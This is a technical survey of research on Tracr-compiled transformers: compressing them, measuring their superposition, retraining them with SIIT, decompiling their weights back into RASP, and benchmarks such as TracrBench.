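A single number can't fully explain how the next head finds its target. Tracr requires categorical keys because an attention score can only multiply a number. With a numerical target, the head could find the largest or smallest value but not one in the middle. It presumably also uses overlaps with other variables, but Lindner and colleagues do not describe how.

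### Whether the source program still applies

Correct output is weak evidence of which algorithm a model uses, even if the model is uncompressed. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) shows this with two Tracr programs that detect the letter "a" followed by "b". One applies a joint rule to the pair. The other computes "the previous letter is a" and "the current letter is b" separately and then combines them. The compiled models agree at all 98 positions of the 30 possible inputs with up to four letters, so testing outputs on those inputs can't tell them apart.

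Whether the compressed sorting model is still faithful depends on which description it is compared with. The RASP program specifies that each token gets a target position and that the second selector matches it with an index, but it leaves the storage format to Tracr, which uses a one-hot vector. The compressed model could therefore still follow the RASP program while the labels on its dimensions have become wrong. Lindner and colleagues conclude that compressed models may not stay faithful to their RASP programs, even with a compression method this restrictive. The changed encoding more directly supports their other point, that the compiler's annotations are no longer an exact ground truth.

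A researcher could settle whether the compressed model still follows the program by swapping the stored targets of two tokens inside it and checking whether the tokens change places in the output. Lindner and colleagues report only the comparison of layer outputs, where a low cosine similarity could mean either a new encoding or a new algorithm.

In the documentation published with the code, Lindner and colleagues describe the embedding as learned in a way that keeps the computation faithful to the uncompressed program. The method aims for this, but the sorting result shows that it does not guarantee it. In the paper, they call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because it undermines the ground truth that makes compiled models useful. They also see an opportunity, since such discrepancies could reveal which encodings networks tend to use.

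The experiments cover only two small programs and one type of compression, so they are weak evidence for any general claim about how far compiled models can shrink. The reduction from 14 dimensions to six also depends heavily on how many input dimensions `frac_prevs` wastes. The sorting result needs less support, because one counterexample is enough to show that a compressed model can reach a low loss without preserving the encoding. The counterexample is fairly strong, since a less constrained method could depart from the original in even more ways. Checking it would take some work, because the repository contains a class for running a compressed transformer but not the code that trains W.

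### How far reversal and sorting can shrink

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, applied the same idea to sorting and to the program that reverses a sequence. Their only change was to apply a ReLU after compressing and decompressing the stream, which can remove small amounts of interference, as in the example with three features.

They did not rely on the labels of the compiled model to measure superposition. Instead they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then calculated pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to direction i, and from these shares the number of effective features:

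```
F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)
```

If four directions have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of dimensions the features need to avoid interfering with each other. By their definition, a model has superposition only if F is greater than its actual number of dimensions.

The reversing model started with 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model had about 10. Bereska and colleagues also trained transformers of the same architecture from scratch, and these ended up with the same numbers of effective features. This suggests that the numbers depend more on the tasks than on how Tracr compiles them. On this measure, Tracr uses almost four times as many dimensions for reversal as the task requires.

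As the stream became narrower, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then stopped rising, so the model never had more effective features than dimensions. With still fewer dimensions, the number of effective features fell too, and eventually the model stopped working. Bereska and colleagues had expected to produce different degrees of superposition this way but could not.

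They suggest that the features in these tasks are not sparse enough. In a program like reversal, every position always has a token, an index and a target, so no variable is ever absent, even though the one-hot vectors that encode them are mostly zeros. In a language model, by contrast, most features are irrelevant to most of the text.

The result from Bereska and colleagues does not necessarily contradict the overlapping positions in `frac_prevs`, because they counted effective features, while Lindner and colleagues looked at the angles between directions they could name. Directions can overlap even when there are no more effective features than dimensions. The programs also differ, since reversal needs every letter and `frac_prevs` can ignore three out of four. Bereska and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that absolute feature counts depend on the autoencoder's settings,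 so the figures 12 and 10 are less reliable than the pattern.

### Training new weights to follow a compiled program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that linear compression leaves the structure of a compiled model unchanged. Components that contain only zeros, such as the empty layers in `frac_prevs`, still contain only zeros after compression. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers instead of reusing Tracr's weights, with the compiled model as a guide to what each component should do.

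The method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, the correct output of `frac_prevs` on the input a a a is 0, 0, 0. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its output on x x x makes the compiled model return 1, 1, 1, because later layers now receive a signal that every token is an x. IIT trains the new model to respond to the same replacement in the same way, which forces its MLP 1 to carry the information that `is_x` carries in the program.

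IIT does not restrict the components that have no role in the program, and they can end up contributing to the answer. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version, SIIT, also replaces the activity of these spare components and penalises any change in the output. The complete loss has three parts:

| Part | Replacement | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour | none | the correct answer |
| IIT | a component that the program uses | whatever the compiled model returns after the same replacement |
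| strictness | a spare component | the correct answer, unchanged |

Compiled models usually have one or two attention heads per layer. The new transformers have up to four, so that some are spare. Training used between 20,000 and 120,000 inputs per task. For the 16 main models, training continued until the first two parts and the strictness test were satisfied on every validation example. Most models took between one and eight hours on one graphics card. The full collection has 85 models based on Tracr programs, plus one based on a circuit from GPT-2.

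The weights of these models look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do. Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of one MLP in three versions of `frac_prevs`. The SIIT model's weights had a very similar distribution to the normally trained model's, while most of the Tracr model's weights were zero.

The new `frac_prevs` follows the program more closely in one test than in another. Replacing the activity of a component that the program uses always changed the output, while replacing a spare component's activity changed it in at most 9% of cases. But this model needed a strictness weight of 10, while the other 15 main models used 1 or less. When Gupta and colleagues disabled all its spare components at once, only 28.9% of the outputs stayed within 0.1 of the original and 84.1% within 0.25, which are large errors for outputs that lie between 0 and 1.

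Gupta and colleagues point out that disabling many components at once can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, so the test may exaggerate the problem. They also found that setting single spare components to zero sometimes had a large effect, so they accept that the circuits may not be entirely faithful to the programs. SIIT makes the spare components irrelevant to differences between inputs, but they can still add a constant that the rest of the model relies on.

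SIIT also controls the computation at a coarser level than Lindner and colleagues' L_layer. It determines which head or MLP carries a variable, but not how that component encodes it. An SIIT version of the sorting model could store the target position as a one-hot vector, a number or something else, and still pass every test. That is enough to evaluate a tool that looks for circuits, but it provides no labels for evaluating one that looks for individual features. Gupta and colleagues propose training at the level of subspaces as a next step.

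Researchers have since used these models instead of compiled ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses SIIT to translate compiled programs into transformers with realistic weights and contrasts this approach with compression by a linear projection.

A model with realistic weights can still lack superposition. Gupta and colleagues say that their models, each of which performs a single task, have too few features to show it. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained several circuits into one transformer with a shared MLP, hoping that individual neurons would come to serve several unrelated tasks, as they do in language models. They designed the circuits by hand instead of compiling them with Tracr.

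They also changed SIIT. Gupta and colleagues intervened on one spare component at a time, which could allow two spare heads to perform the same function, each compensating when the other was replaced. Anders and Garriga-Alonso included each spare component in the intervention with 50% probability, so training sometimes replaced all of them together. They released the trained models but did not have time to check whether any neuron in them serves more than one task.

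## Whether the program can be recovered from compiled weights

Compilation discards everything in a program that does not affect the computation, including names such as `is_x`, unused lines and the intermediate results of merged operations. For example, a merged Map for 2(x + 1) has the same lookup table as a Map for 2x + 2.

Different programs can compile to the same weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) gives the example of two programs that process a selector width. One takes its absolute value and the other replaces negative numbers with 0. A selector width is never negative, so both operations leave it unchanged. They have the same lookup table, so no decompiler could determine which one the programmer wrote.

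The algorithm itself is still readable in the weights, because every s-op has its own subspace, every elementwise operation has its table, and every selector has its predicate in a QK matrix.

### Reading frac_prevs from its weights

A person who knows how Tracr works could recover `frac_prevs` as follows, with the vocabulary a, b, c, x and a maximum length of 5:

1. The embeddings identify the input dimensions, since each token and each position has a dimension of its own.
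2. In MLP 1, W₁ has a single 1, in the row for "x", and W₂ writes the result to a dimension that the embeddings never use. Call this dimension m. It marks every "x".
3. In Attn 2, the reader multiplies the query and key matrices and divides by the square root of the query length, which gives the QK matrix. Its rows and columns for positions contain the table below.
4. The OV matrix has a single 1, which copies m to another unused dimension. The unembedding reads the output from there.

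| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 | key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| query 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| query 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| query 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each query selects the keys up to and including its own position, so the predicate is `<=`. The BOS token scores 50 for every query, which confirms that 100 means "selected" and 0 means "not selected". The head therefore averages the marks for "x" over all positions so far, which is what `frac_prevs` does.

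The reader has to guess the rule behind the table. The triangle makes that easy here, but a more complicated predicate might have no obvious short description. The table also covers only positions 0 to 4, so it doesn't show what the program would do at position 5.

*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023) describes how software could do the same block by block. The software would convert each lookup table and predicate into a Python dictionary and use ready-made code for the operations that never vary. Baker credits this procedure to Friedman and colleagues, though their method trains readable models rather than taking compiled ones apart.

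### What a rotation hides

Rotating the residual stream, which Lindner and colleagues suggested as a harder test for interpretability tools, would hide the triangle. Consider only the first two positions, and rotate their two dimensions by 45 degrees:

| | Original entries | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| first row | 100, 0 | 150, −50 |
| second row | 100, 100 | 50, 50 |

The predicate is no longer visible in the entries, but the model still computes the same scores, because the rotation changes the embeddings in the same way. If p_i is the rotated embedding of position i, the original table comes back from:

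```
score(i, j) = p_i W_QK p_jᵀ
```

The s-ops that the program computes have no embeddings, but their directions can still be found. The hidden units of an MLP are not part of the residual stream, so the rotation does not change them, and each row of W₂ gives the direction in which a hidden unit writes. The rotation removes no information, but it prevents a reader from recovering the program by looking at single entries, and it breaks any tool that expects one variable per dimension. Compression to fewer dimensions is harder to handle because variables then have to share directions.

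### A network that outputs RASP code

Thurnherr and Riesen trained a transformer to translate compiled weights back into RASP. They wrote a generator that produces random programs for the training data. It starts with a pool containing `tokens` and `indices`, then repeatedly picks a random operation, fills its inputs from the pool and adds the result to the pool. After a while, it begins to remove each variable once an operation has used it, until only one is left, which becomes the output.

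They then discarded unsuitable programs, including those that failed to compile, failed Tracr's validator, or contained more than two SequenceMaps, which could make compilation take minutes. As they describe it, the validator removes programs that average non-categorical values over more than one position, which would exclude `frac_prevs`. About 533,000 programs remained, each with 5 to 12 lines.

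The decompiler receives one input vector for each weight matrix. The vector contains the matrix's entries, padded with zeros to a fixed length, and a few numbers that describe the matrix's shape, layer and purpose. The architecture is based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. One half processes the weights, and the other outputs the program piece by piece. Each line of RASP consists of four pieces, one for the operation and three for its inputs.

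Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it received the correct beginning of the program before predicting each piece. In the other, it had to continue from its own output:

| | With the correct beginning | From its own output |
|---|---|---|
| identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| compiles | 60% | 91% |
| functionally equivalent | 41% | 73% |

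The abstract combines the 30% from one column with the 73% from the other. Only the right-hand column describes actual decompiling, because a user with an unknown model cannot supply the correct beginning of the program. The higher rate of equivalent programs in that column makes sense, because two independent lines can come in either order, and a decompiler that uses its own earlier output as input can continue consistently with it.

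Some of the successes behind the 73% figure may come from simple functions that occur often. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% produced the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had identical code. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs, and Thurnherr and Riesen describe no step that removes test programs already in the training set. A recovered program that produces the right outputs may also use a different algorithm from the one in the weights, which matters if the aim is to explain the model.

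The decompiler has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. A person still has to interpret its output, and even a RASP program of 5 to 12 lines can take several minutes to understand. Thurnherr and Riesen did not try compressed models, but proposed them as a next step.

### Compressed and retrained models

Baker had tried compressed models a year earlier, in a master's thesis at Cambridge. He also co-wrote *Towards meta-models for automated interpretability* with Langosco and others. A meta-model is a network that takes another network's weights as input. According to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, the meta-models paper uses them to generate RASP code from compiled Tracr models and to detect trojans, or hidden malicious behaviours, in image models. The figures below are from Baker's thesis.

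Baker also generated random programs, with up to 15 operations, and trained meta-models on three kinds of transformer:

1. Compiled models came straight from Tracr.
2. Compressed models kept Tracr's weights but had a residual stream of half the width, with a learned matrix W as in the method of Lindner and colleagues.
3. Retrained models had the same narrow stream, but all their weights started at random and learned to reproduce the compiled model's output at every layer.

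Baker had to write his own code to train W. When he trained it on the layer outputs alone, the compressed models matched the compiled model's final answers only about 70% of the time, with some at 0%. In one test on a sorting program, W had discarded the dimensions that hold the output. Adding a loss on the final answers raised the average match to 97.8%.

To feed a model's weights to the meta-model, Baker cut them into blocks of up to 512 numbers and labelled each block with the kind of matrix it came from. The meta-models had the architecture of GPT-2 and predicted the whole program at once:

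| | Compiled | Compressed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| models in the dataset | about 900,000 | 150,000 | 71,000 |
| program pieces correct | 73.04% | 66.38% | 60.18% |
| programs at least 50% correct | 95.4% | 87% | 88.9% |
| programs at least 90% correct | 13.27% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| programs entirely correct | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Some pieces of a program are easy to guess, so a program that is 60% correct may be less of a success than it looks. For instance, operations with few inputs have blanks in the remaining places, and a meta-model can learn common patterns like this without using the weights. Baker reports no baseline that ignores the weights. The share of programs that are at least half correct barely depends on the kind of model, but the share that are at least 90% correct is close to zero for retrained models. This would be expected if many of the correct pieces were the easy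 ones.

The table also can't show how much harder realistic weights are to decompile, because the datasets differ in size and Baker used a smaller meta-model for the compressed and retrained models. Baker was unsure whether compression explained the lower accuracy. The correct answers are also less certain for these models, because a compressed model may not match every detail of its source program. Compression changed the encoding in Lindner and colleagues' sorting model, for example.

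Even on compiled models, Baker recovered far fewer complete programs than Thurnherr and Riesen, but the two results are hard to compare. Baker's programs could be longer, and his meta-model had no access to its own earlier output. His scoring was also strict. If the meta-model left out one line, every later line moved up and usually counted as wrong. He did not measure how many of the programs marked wrong were functionally equivalent to the originals.

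His error analysis shows that the meta-model struggled most with Maps, and that it often missed one when several MLPs shared a layer. In one example, two consecutive Maps had ended up in one MLP, and the meta-model predicted only one of them. It also confused similar functions, such as different comparisons. Some of these errors came from the meta-model, since separate MLPs in one layer still write to separate subspaces. Others may be unavoidable, because a merged chain of Maps leaves only a single table.

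### Programs with a purpose

Both decompilers were trained and tested on random programs. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) object that such programs are often hard to decipher and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. They assembled 121 programs for recognisable tasks, such as sorting, reversing the two halves of a sequence or checking for palindromes, and published them with their compiled models.

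They first asked GPT-4 to write all 121 programs, and a program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 test inputs, according to a Python function written by hand.
3. It passes Tracr's validator.
4. It compiles.
5. The compiled model gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

The fifth check can catch compilation errors that the validator misses, but the checks still depend on the Python functions being correct. The prime-number test that Thurnherr and Scheurer print as an example classifies 4 as prime because its loop ends before trying the divisor 2. Comparing it with a reference function that has the same mistake would not reveal the error.

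GPT-4 wrote 49 correct programs, and Thurnherr wrote the rest by hand. Thurnherr and Scheurer then used 20 of the programs as examples in the prompt and tested several language models on the other 101. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 57 of them (56%) with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. These figures are for language models from 2024 and don't measure how well current ones perform.

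Most of the successes were on easy programs. Many of the tasks, such as cubing every element, need only one Map, because Map accepts any Python function. When Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by its number of RASP operations, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.29 out of 1.

The gap between RASP and Python shows that writing compilable RASP was much harder for these models than understanding the tasks. Thurnherr and Scheurer suspect that the models had seen too little RASP in training. Tracr's restrictions could also have contributed, since a correct RASP program counts as a failure if Tracr compiles it incorrectly. The overall pass rate does not separate these causes.

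TracrBench is too small to train a decompiler, and Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend it only for testing. It would be a good test for the decompilers above, which have not been tried on programs that somebody wrote for a purpose.

### Telling programs apart without decompiling them

A more modest goal is to tell whether two models run the same program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva) compares six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting.

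The comparison uses Tracr's weights only indirectly. Sun and Toneva compiled each program and then used SIIT, Gupta and colleagues' training method, to produce 100 new networks that follow it. These networks have 2 to 6 layers and between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, and all reach at least 96% accuracy. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about where the programs came from. According to one passage, Sun and Toneva combined existing RASP routines, but according to another, they learned the programs with Friedman and colleagues' method.

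Their measure, congruity, compares the vectors inside three networks, two that follow the same program and one that follows another. It is based on whether the first two are more similar to each other than to the third. Two networks count as similar if a linear map can turn the vectors of one into those of the other, so rotating a residual stream doesn't affect the result. Congruity is 0 if networks with the same program are always more similar to each other, and close to 1 if the program has no effect on similarity.

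Different sorting programs had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, compared with 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs. The choice of program therefore has an effect that remains after retraining with a different architecture, and related algorithms have similar effects. But congruity shows whether two networks are alike, not what either of them computes, and the result covers one small task.

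### From compiled weights to trained ones

Recovering a program from compiled weights is a limited achievement, because Tracr's rules are public and a programmer could write software that reverses them. Baker acknowledges this, and chose a learned decompiler because he hoped it would also work on ordinary trained models. His results on retrained models offer little support for that hope. Thurnherr and Riesen show that a network can learn Tracr's layout from examples, but not that it could interpret weights with a different layout.

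In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with small, trained GPT-2-style transformers and need no compiled examples. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in a variant of RASP with softmax attention, which is exact if each layer normalization behaves like a linear function. To find what a head compares, they multiply its query and key matrices by the token and position embeddings, the same calculation that recovers a predicate after a rotation.

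The resulting program can be exponentially larger than the network. Huang and colleagues therefore remove parts that barely affect the output and try to replace the rest with simple operations from a library, such as "key equals query". They accept the shorter program if it matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

This often produced short, readable programs for networks that worked on longer inputs than they saw in training. The method did not succeed on networks that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on more entangled mechanisms that do not resemble a program. Tests on Tracr models cannot show how a decompiler handles such a network, because every Tracr model is compiled from a RASP program.
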